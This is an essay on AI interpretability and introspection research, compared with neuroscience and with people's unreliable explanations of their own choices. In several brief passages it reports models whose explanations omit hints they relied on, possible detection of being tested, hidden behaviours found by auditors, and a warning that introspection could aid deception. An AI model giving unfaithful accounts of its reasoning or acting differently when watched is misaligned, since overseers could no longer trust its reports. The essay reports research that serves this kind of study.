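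Lindsey obtained a pattern for a word such as "dust" by asking the model to talk about dust, recording its activations and subtracting its average activations for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, Lindsey added the dust pattern to the model's activations while it answered, and on control trials added nothing.

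To succeed, the model had to report a thought and identify it correctly in a coherent answer. It had to report the thought before using the word, since otherwise it could have inferred the thought from seeing "dust" in its own text. With 50 randomly selected words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best place and strength. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials.

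A 20 per cent success rate is low, but a model that was guessing would hardly ever name the right word. The injections also didn't simply make the model more inclined to answer yes, because it didn't say yes any more often when Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no.

The failures were often odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms. Even the successful answers contained details the model may have made up, such as descriptions of how the thought felt.

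Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations from just before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. So its answer depended partly on a trace of its earlier internal activity, which a researcher could fake.

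Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that detecting an injection is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. Lindsey's injections both altered the model's activations and put it in an unusual state, so a model that could only detect something unusual would do just as well at telling trials with an injection from trials without one. To separate these possibilities, they added a "gaslight" condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

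Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment on the same Claude models, because people outside Anthropic can't alter those models' activations. Opus 4.1 might have done better than the open models. It also named the injected concept in its successful trials, which takes more than detecting that something is unusual. But given their results, we can't tell from the original experiment what the model was detecting.

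They also re-examined studies in which models predicted facts about their own activations. In one study, a prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model then had to predict the strength of each belief in its activations, choosing from three categories. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 48 per cent right on one version of the task. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 57 per cent. Because the classifier scored higher without access to the activations, the model's score is no evidence that it drew on them.

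The dispute is partly over what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states as states. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity crossed some threshold, without monitoring itself in any richer sense. Lindsey claims only that models have a limited and highly unreliable kind of awareness, and accepts that the experiments don't directly demonstrate that models represent their own states as states.

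Training can make models much better at the task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models that detected injections up to 95.5 per cent of the time and identified 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms. The paper takes this as a sign that models have introspective abilities they don't normally use. Singh and colleagues suspect that the training may instead add a special-purpose detector. Either would help catch interference with a model, but a model could detect injected concepts very well and still be unable to report what caused its decisions.

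### Letting another model describe the activations

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train a second model to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first copy receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it in English. The second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the first copy when the second one gets close. They measure success as:

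fraction explained = 1 − E ÷ E₀

E is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and E₀ is what that distance would be if the second copy always produced the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have been useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English, and the descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. The researchers also repeated the earlier rhyming experiment. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, and used the difference to alter the model's activations. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

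A description of a model's activations can also contain information that the model fails to give when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, an open model, could identify details such as a blogger's age group or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text.

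Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld object that the training only requires a description to identify an activation. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy of the model may need only the claim about words to rebuild the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

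This matters most when researchers want to know something the model hasn't revealed, such as whether it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned such suspicions less often when they made a test more realistic. That is good evidence that some internal state tracks the difference. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the state might register only that a prompt looks artificial, without the model believing that it is being tested.

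The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, one might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and check them by other means. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that more training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details, although a different training method limited the increase. So a system that describes another system's activations, like a person explaining their own choice, can give an account that mixes informative parts with made-up ones that sound just as plausible.

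### How much is this like confabulation?

People and models are most alike in that their explanations can sound convincing whether or not they are right. Johansson's participants were as confident and detailed about faces they hadn't chosen as about faces they had. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found something similar when language models explained their attempts to improve software. The models' explanations were coherent on both of two tasks, but on one, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right, and on the other, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded. So Altman's Davos test has the same weakness for models as for people.

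The comparison is weaker on sincerity. A person who confabulates believes what they are saying, but it is unclear whether a model believes its explanations in any comparable sense. When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that is plainly visible in the prompt, ignorance isn't the obvious reason. Training may have taught it to write the kind of solution people expect, which doesn't usually mention a hint. Lindsey also warns that better introspection could make models better at deception, so it would not necessarily make their explanations more informative.

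People also have an advantage when they guess at their own motives, because they draw on experience of people and are people themselves. A model that learned its explanations from human writing draws on experience of people too, so we should expect it to go wrong where it works differently from us, as Claude did with addition. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a small set of internal patterns in Claude plays a special role, somewhat like that of the brain activity people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning. If that is right, models may be able to report some of their processing well and have to guess at the rest, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do.

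However, models are far easier to check than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with and without a hint, and measure how much the hint affects that model's answer to that question, whereas a shopper can't choose the same stockings a thousand times with no memory of the previous attempts. Researchers can then alter the model's activations to test an explanation, as they did with the addition table, but they can't do this to a judge.

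On their own, today's models don't seem to explain themselves more reliably than people do, and they sometimes describe their methods less accurately than any person would. Their advantage is that other people can run checks on them. A customer who asks a chatbot why it rejected a refund gets only its answer, without those checks.

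## Is an AI system easier to explain than a brain?

AI systems are much easier to examine than brains, which ought to make them easier to explain, and for some simple behaviours it already has. But researchers can know what every part of a system is doing without understanding how the system works, and that is roughly their position with large language models.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, tested the 442,368 neurons of one language model one at a time, pushing each neuron's activation up and then down and asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

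Researchers cannot record or control every neuron in a person's brain. Electrodes can record single neurons in a patient, but they reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion. Functional MRI, which tracks activity through changes in blood flow, covers the whole brain but in much less detail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives its typical resolution as 27 cubic millimetres, so each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Drugs, magnetic pulses and electric currents can change activity in a human brain, but they usually affect many neurons at once. Biologists have finer control in mice and flies, where they can use light to switch selected cells on and off.

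People also remember earlier questions, which can affect their later answers. With a model, researchers can run the same prompt again with the same random choices, change a single activation and see what difference it makes.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that this "perfect access" should make AI easier to understand than living things, which biologists understand well despite much poorer measurements. Goodfire sells interpretability research, so it has a reason to be hopeful, but it is right about the access. However, only people with a model's weights have that access, and companies keep the weights of most leading models secret.

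### What wiring diagrams have explained

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986. Such maps helped them work out which neurons make the worm back away when something touches its head. But forty years later, nobody can use the map alone to predict what a worm will do. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one neuron affects another or whether it excites or inhibits the other. The worm's neurons also influence each other through chemicals that drift between cells without following the mapped connections.

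The connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, completed in 2024, has nearly 140,000 neurons. Researchers combined it with estimates of which chemical each neuron releases to build a computer simulation. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted other neurons that the fly needs to start feeding.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only small pieces of brain at this level of detail. A 2025 map covers a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. The researchers had also recorded many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos, and they found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect to each other. This describes how that part of the brain is wired, but it doesn't explain anything the mouse did. The researchers also can't test an idea on the same brain,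 because they had to cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices to map it.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) points out that even a perfect map of the connections between neurons would not show how each neuron turns its inputs into an output. The developers of an artificial neural network have this information and the strength of every connection from the start, but they still can't explain most of what their models do.

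### Three video games on a known chip

Jonas and Kording suspected that neuroscientists had a similar problem. Many of their colleagues believed that bigger datasets would help them understand the brain. But nobody could check whether the methods for analysing those datasets worked, because nobody knew the right answers. So Jonas and Kording tried the methods on a system that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas said of the chip that "unlike anything in biology, we understand it on every level".

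An engineering student can explain how such a chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Then it reads the next instruction. The part that adds consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would produce this kind of explanation.

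The researchers had all the data they could want. Another team had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This wiring map, the chip's connectome, was good enough to simulate the voltage on every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. The games served as the chip's "behaviours", but the simulation covered only each game's start-up because it was too slow for play and had no joystick.

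To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that were each necessary for all three games, 200 for only two and 186 for only one. Each of those 186 does a small, general job, such as a step in adding two numbers, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that some of them were specialised for one game, such as Donkey Kong.

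Jonas and Kording also imitated a common way of studying single neurons, which is to measure how a neuron's firing changes with what an animal sees. They counted a transistor as firing whenever it switched from off to on. The firing of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, and know from the chip's design that none is directly related to the pixel's brightness. They suggest that the transistors were probably responding to differences between stages of the game.

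The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about brains:

| Method | Result on the chip | Why it explained little |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting parts by their connections | Several "types" of transistor, such as those that store data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Measuring how transistors fire together | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination across groups, as in brains | Very simple interactions produced the same statistics |
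| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms were a by-product of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Researchers identified them by comparison with 25 signals they already knew |

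The methods found real structure in the chip's activity, but unlike the student's explanation, they didn't show how the chip's parts work together to carry out instructions.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain works more slowly than a microprocessor, does far more at once, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules made of smaller modules, as the chip does. The test also put the methods at a disadvantage. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the programs on the game cartridges, so a chip that can run any program is a poor place to look for parts devoted to one game.

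Even so, the study is strong evidence that unlimited data is not enough to explain a system. If these methods can't explain a chip with a few thousand identical parts, their results on brains deserve more caution than they often get. Jonas and Kording don't conclude that the brain is beyond understanding. They think they would have learned more by making the chip do one calculation at a time, or by starting from a theory. Someone who knew that chips contain adders, for example, could look for one.

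Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs, so they can already isolate a calculation, as Anthropic's researchers did with addition. But they often lack a theory of what they are looking for, and someone searching Claude for the schoolbook method of addition would have been looking for the wrong thing. They also need to test their methods on systems whose workings they already know, since a method can produce convincing results where there is little to find. For example, some common measures of how meaningful a network's features look can give similar scores to a trained network and one with random weights.

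### The same methods and the same mistakes

Researchers who study AI systems often use versions of methods that neuroscientists developed first. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fields and finds similar mistakes in both.

Neuroscientists use decoding to find out what information a pattern of brain activity contains. They might train a simple classifier on brain scans until it can tell whether a person is looking at a face or a house. A probe does the same with a network's activations. In its simplest form, it calculates a weighted sum:

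score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The activations are a₁ to aₙ, and training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. To detect whether a statement is true, for example, researchers train the probe on activations from statements known to be true or false, so that true statements get positive scores and false ones get negative scores. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that correctly classified 94 per cent of new, unambiguous statements using activations from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a small open model. They conclude that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has worked out what is true.

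Hu and colleagues warn that information can be present without being used. Researchers can use activity in many parts of the visual system to decode what kind of object a person is looking at, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how the person will categorise it. Language models likewise encode facts about grammar that they don't need for their task. So the truth probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes true statements from false ones, but not that the model uses that information when answering. To test that, researchers have to remove or alter the information and see whether the answer changes.

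For more than a century, doctors have used lesion studies to learn what parts of the brain do, by observing what patients can't do after an injury. Researchers do the equivalent in a neural network through ablation, setting a component's activation to zero or some neutral value and measuring the effect. Ablation is far more precise than a stroke, but it can mislead in the same way.

One problem is that other parts may compensate for the damage. In zebra finches, silencing one song region disrupts singing immediately, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the birds recover. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing the region also disrupts circuits further along, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on that region. When researchers ablate one of a language model's attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, later components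 can partly make up for the loss, by an amount that depends on the input. A small effect from ablation therefore doesn't show that a component was doing little.

A study of mice shows how to deal with this. While a mouse waits for a signal to move, activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. So each side could maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side would have shown that the plan survived, but not that the other side had preserved it.

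In single-cell recording, neuroscientists measure one neuron's activity while an animal sees or does various things. They found some cells that respond to edges at a particular angle and others that respond to faces. Although some once thought such cells might explain how the brain recognises objects, information also turned out to be spread across many cells. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode details of an animal's task after they excluded every neuron that responded selectively to those details.

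AI researchers had a similar experience with "cat neurons", which they found in networks that classify images. The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018) reports that a DeepMind team deleted such neurons to test how much they mattered, and the networks' performance hardly changed. Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, were hard to interpret because they responded to things that seemed unrelated.

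Their main response was to look for features, patterns across many neurons, instead of studying neurons singly. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. The tool has many more patterns than the network has neurons, but training pushes it to use only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each pattern will then stand for one recognisable thing.

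In 2023 this method worked well on a tiny model with 512 neurons, in which researchers found a feature for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that the results on larger models disappointed many of them. Different teams obtained different features from the same model, and the God feature responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text and sometimes to text with no obvious connection to religion. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods. Hu and colleagues are more hopeful because, although individual features change from one training run to the next, the broader set of patterns they cover is more stable. They suggest that researchers may have been looking for an explanation at the wrong level.

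### Does each neuron have one meaning?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on single neurons too soon. The best-known evidence for polysemantic neurons was a neuron in Inception v1, a 2014 image network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the neuron famous, now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it responds to a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

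Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings do so because they acquire related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the neuron after training might think it had two unrelated meanings. Another neuron responded mainly to "pr", but also to gibberish in web addresses and to some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, both contained "pr" words.

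In 2023, Cammarata's team at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now estimates that about 70 per cent of neurons in a random sample of 500 from the same model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a newer model, Cammarata's estimate is about 90 per cent. Another 7 per cent or so of its neurons have two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain 2 to 4 per cent.

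*I Can See Everything*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz, warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent compares different models and different tests. The 2023 project measured how well a written explanation matched a neuron's activity, which is a stricter test than judging whether the neuron has one main job. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on how closely one looks at weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and it is a matter of judgement whether that counts as one meaning.

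*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports part of the claim with experiments. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations from another Qwen model each time it ran, its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. The model therefore seems to depend mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

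That is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom relates to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that a simulation could have undone. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the Bible. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "John", because the program is John the Ripper and the Bible question is about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone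 and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Facts are therefore spread across many neurons, but most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so researchers can still make sense of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* likewise found that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than features from sparse autoencoders, which weakens the reason for replacing neurons with features.

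The older view may still be right about another part of a language model, the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer and to which each layer adds its results. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that models pack extra concepts into this list, where space is short, but not into the neurons, where the packing would cause too much interference.

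If these researchers are right, neurons in language models may be easier to label than many neurons in a mouse. Researchers at Columbia University analysed recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex and found that most neurons respond to several kinds of information, according to UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile*. Specialised neurons were more common in areas that process the senses. The comparison is loose, because the Columbia researchers measured what cells respond to during one task. A cell with several responses might turn out to have one job if anyone could trace its effects as Shone and Dunlap did.

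Labels for neurons have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. They helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. A developer who only asked the model questions could easily have missed this.

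Neel Nanda's main objection is that a list of meanings may still leave out something important. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The example is fanciful, but the objection is serious because the same problem arises with the chip. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor did, but a list of 3,510 correct labels would still not have told them how the chip runs a program.

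Researchers have explained how an AI model's neurons or features work together in some simple cases. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced how the model first arrived at Texas and then went from Texas to Austin. Neuroscientists have no explanation this detailed of how a person answers the same question. But Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods explain only a narrow set of prompts, abilities and neurons. Nobody has explained in this way how a model writes a long report or comes to break a rule.

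### Is only one of them a black box?

Some people think it is a mistake to call AI systems black boxes. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence, because they behave in the ways that lead us to call people intelligent. Vannacci (2026) replied in a letter to the journal, *AI and the human mind*, that Chen and colleagues were treating both people and models as black boxes, when only people are.

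Vannacci argues that intelligence is the best explanation we have for what people do, because nobody fully understands the mechanisms of the human mind. But engineers designed language models and know the principle on which they work, which is statistical optimisation for predicting the next piece of text. On this view, that principle already explains the models' behaviour, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. To show that a model is intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

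In a longer essay in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci accepts that it is often hard to reconstruct how a model arrived at an answer, but argues that this complexity doesn't make the model mysterious in principle. Vannacci adds that our ignorance of human thought doesn't entitle us to say we don't know how the systems we built work. This could serve as a reply to Pichai, although Vannacci was writing about intelligence, not about whether companies should release their models.

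Keller and Eisenmann argue the opposite, without mentioning the letter. They agree that engineers understand the hardware, the arithmetic and the training objective, but say that nobody could predict a model's abilities from these. They add that a simple objective need not lead to simple processing. Evolution, for example, favours whatever survives and reproduces, and this has led animals to defend territories and form social bonds.

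They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Vannacci's "known generative mechanism" covers the objective and the arithmetic, but very little of the procedure that training produced. Similarly, someone could know that Donkey Kong is meant to entertain, and know every transistor in the chip that runs it, without knowing why the gorilla throws a barrel at a particular moment.

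Saying that a model predicts the next word is also too general to explain a particular answer. It applies equally to right and wrong answers, and to a model that adds by carrying the 1 and one that adds as Claude does. If a patient asks why a model recommended one drug over another, saying that it predicts text doesn't answer the question, because it would also have been predicting text if it had recommended the other drug.

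Vannacci's test for intelligence also runs into problems when applied to people. Biologists know that evolution shaped the brain, and they have a good account of how a single neuron fires. If knowing how a system was produced and how its smallest parts behave were enough to explain it, the brain would not be much of a black box either. And if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the activity of their neurons, people would fail the test, because their behaviour would no longer require anything beyond the known mechanism. It would be odd to conclude from this that they had stopped being intelligent.

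Vannacci is right, though, that people's ignorance of AI differs from their ignorance of the brain. A neuroscientist may never get the measurements needed to explain a decision, whereas a company can run as many experiments on its model as it is willing to pay for. The company may still fail to explain the model's decision, because the methods are immature, but it chose how much effort to put in before releasing the model.

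## Should AI be held to the same standard of explanation as people?

We don't expect a judge to say which neurons led to a ruling. According to the equal opacity argument, we shouldn't expect the equivalent from AI either, because human decisions are just as opaque. The best-known version is in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018), by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, who worked in philosophy, computer science and law at the University of Otago in New Zealand.

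Zerilli and colleagues were replying in part to a House of Lords committee, which wrote in 2018 that nobody should deploy AI that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation when an algorithm makes a decision about someone. They object only to requiring the explanation to describe the system's inner workings, since we never demand that of people.

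### Reasons instead of neurons

If Mary stays home on a Saturday night, we might explain that she overspent last week and is saving to buy a house. In explaining it this way, we take Dennett's intentional stance, because we refer only to what Mary believes and wants. A list of the states of billions of neurons would not help a friend who wondered why she hadn't come out.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same structure. A judge passing sentence must consider more beliefs than Mary does, and the law may require the judge to state them, but the judge is still giving practical reasons, which are reasons that justify an action. People need such reasons to decide whether to appeal. So if an algorithm takes over part of the judge's work, the defendant is owed reasons of that kind and nothing deeper.

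A neural network doesn't have Mary's beliefs and desires, so the researchers suggest other ways to explain its decisions. A car insurer could tell a driver how much each factor, such as age or night driving, raised or lowered the estimated risk. It could say what would have changed the quote, for example that the driver would have got the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of their driving had been at night. It could also describe a similar customer, or say what share of drivers in the same age group got that rate.

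The reasons judges give for a decision may not be the ones that led them to it. Zerilli and colleagues note that a judge may settle on a fair outcome and then look for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because the trial judge saw the witness in person. We accept these limits in judges, so it seems unfair to bar a neural network from court for having similar ones.

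On this view, the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what decides. A parole board and a parole algorithm should both face regular independent review, while a system that recommends films might need only a certificate. The researchers allow one main exception. If AI could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for AI would probably be justified to make sure it did.

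They also consider the objection that one algorithm can decide millions of cases. They answer that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that anyone with so much influence should meet a higher standard. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes much of the objection. A large bank's credit model decides far more applications than any one loan officer, so by the same rule the bank should explain the model more thoroughly than it explains any officer the model replaces.

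### Are we flattering ourselves?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, defends neural networks by comparing criticism of them to a mistake in animal psychology. In some experiments, researchers tested human children on a caregiver's lap but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. Buckner argues that people make the same mistake when they complain that nobody can interpret a neural network, because people can't reliably report what caused their own decisions either.

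Buckner gives the example of a method for finding out what a unit in an image network detects, in which researchers adjust a picture until the unit responds as strongly as possible. With a Google network, this produced strange hybrids such as "pig-snails" and "camel-birds", which made the network seem alien. Other researchers used the method on a neuron in a live monkey's brain and got pictures that were just as strange.

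Buckner also relies on evidence from split-brain patients and the experiments with swapped photographs, although people probably notice more of the swaps than the early results suggested. But Buckner is comparing minds, not proposing rules for AI, and accepts that "there may be good reasons to demand more" from deep learning systems than from people, so the two can call for different rules even if they are equally opaque.

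### The sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend holding AI and people to different standards of explanation. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor sent a false reading to software that automatically adjusted the aircraft's angle, and the software pushed the nose down.

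From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose. This description is accurate but hardly helps anyone prevent the next crash, because many different designs could have led to the same false "belief". The useful explanation is that the software relied heavily on one sensor, since engineers can then change the design so that a single failure can't bring down a plane.

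Defenders of a single standard could point out that we also look for mechanisms when something goes wrong with a person, and Günther and Kasirzadeh agree. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, we attribute the shouting to the disorder, not to a wish to insult people. But Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we can often examine an algorithm's design when we can't examine a brain's, and that we can change an algorithm far more easily. In their view, this control makes us more responsible for what algorithms decide than for what other people decide, so we should hold algorithms to a higher standard unless there is a good reason not to. One such reason might be that the standard would prevent a breakthrough by a powerful but opaque system. They add that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that limits how far anyone may look inside them.

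The Boeing software differs from a neural network because engineers decided how it would work, so nobody needed interpretability research to find out that it depended on one sensor. To see how far the case applies to neural networks, we have to separate what their developers choose from what training produces.

Developers still choose which data a network receives, what it learns to predict and what happens when information is missing. Any of these choices can introduce a fault comparable to the bad sensor in the Boeing case. For example, a credit model that depends on one agency's records will make mistakes whenever the agency confuses two people with the same name. An investigator can discover this without understanding the network's weights. The Boeing case is therefore a good reason to require developers to document and check these choices, whether or not the rest of the system is a black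 box.

It gives much weaker support for demanding an explanation of what the network learned. Researchers can sometimes trace a fault to its source, as they did with Claude's stray replies in Russian, but they often have no design like Boeing's to consult. Günther and Kasirzadeh's claim that "we can design algorithms the way we like them to be" is also less true of trained networks, because nobody chooses the weights. Developers therefore have less control over how a network decides than Boeing had over its software. But they still decide whether to release the network, and their lack of control over its mechanism is a reason to take care with that decision.

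### Some systems may have no reasons to give

Günther and Kasirzadeh also doubt that every AI system has something like reasons. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, x₁ to x₁₂₀₀, each representing the colour of a pixel. One of the features that decides the answer might be:

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

The network may be very accurate, but this feature doesn't correspond to anything we have a word for, such as four legs or a tail. Even if the network would have answered "dog" had the second pixel been blue, that won't reliably tell us what it will do with the next picture. On Dennett's view, we should ascribe a belief to something only if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a network a "proper" black box. Since we can't explain it by reasons, they think we have to explain it by its design.

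Explaining the system by its design may be impossible as well. The formula describes what the network calculates, but not why that calculation picks out dogs, so it is not a design explanation, just as a list of voltages would not be. If nobody can explain a system by reasons or by design, then requiring an explanation for a particular use means banning the system from that use. A ban might be right for deciding who gets bail but absurd for sorting holiday photos. To judge whether a ban is right, we need to know what harm an unexplained mistake would do.

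People can't say exactly how they recognise a dog either. We don't mind, because we can look at the dog ourselves. The lack of reasons matters more when someone has to accept a decision they can't check. The formula is also invented. More recent research found that many neurons in language models have one main meaning, which suggests that features as meaningless to us as this one are rarer than people thought in 2021.

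We may not have to choose one kind of explanation for a whole system. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) compares interpreting language models to studying unfamiliar cultures. Social scientists who do this have long had to decide when strange behaviour has reasons they haven't yet understood and when it is better explained in other terms. Similarly, a model's stated reasons might be a good guide to why it recommended one contract over another but useless for explaining why it suddenly began repeating the same word.

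### Does being able to look create a duty to look?

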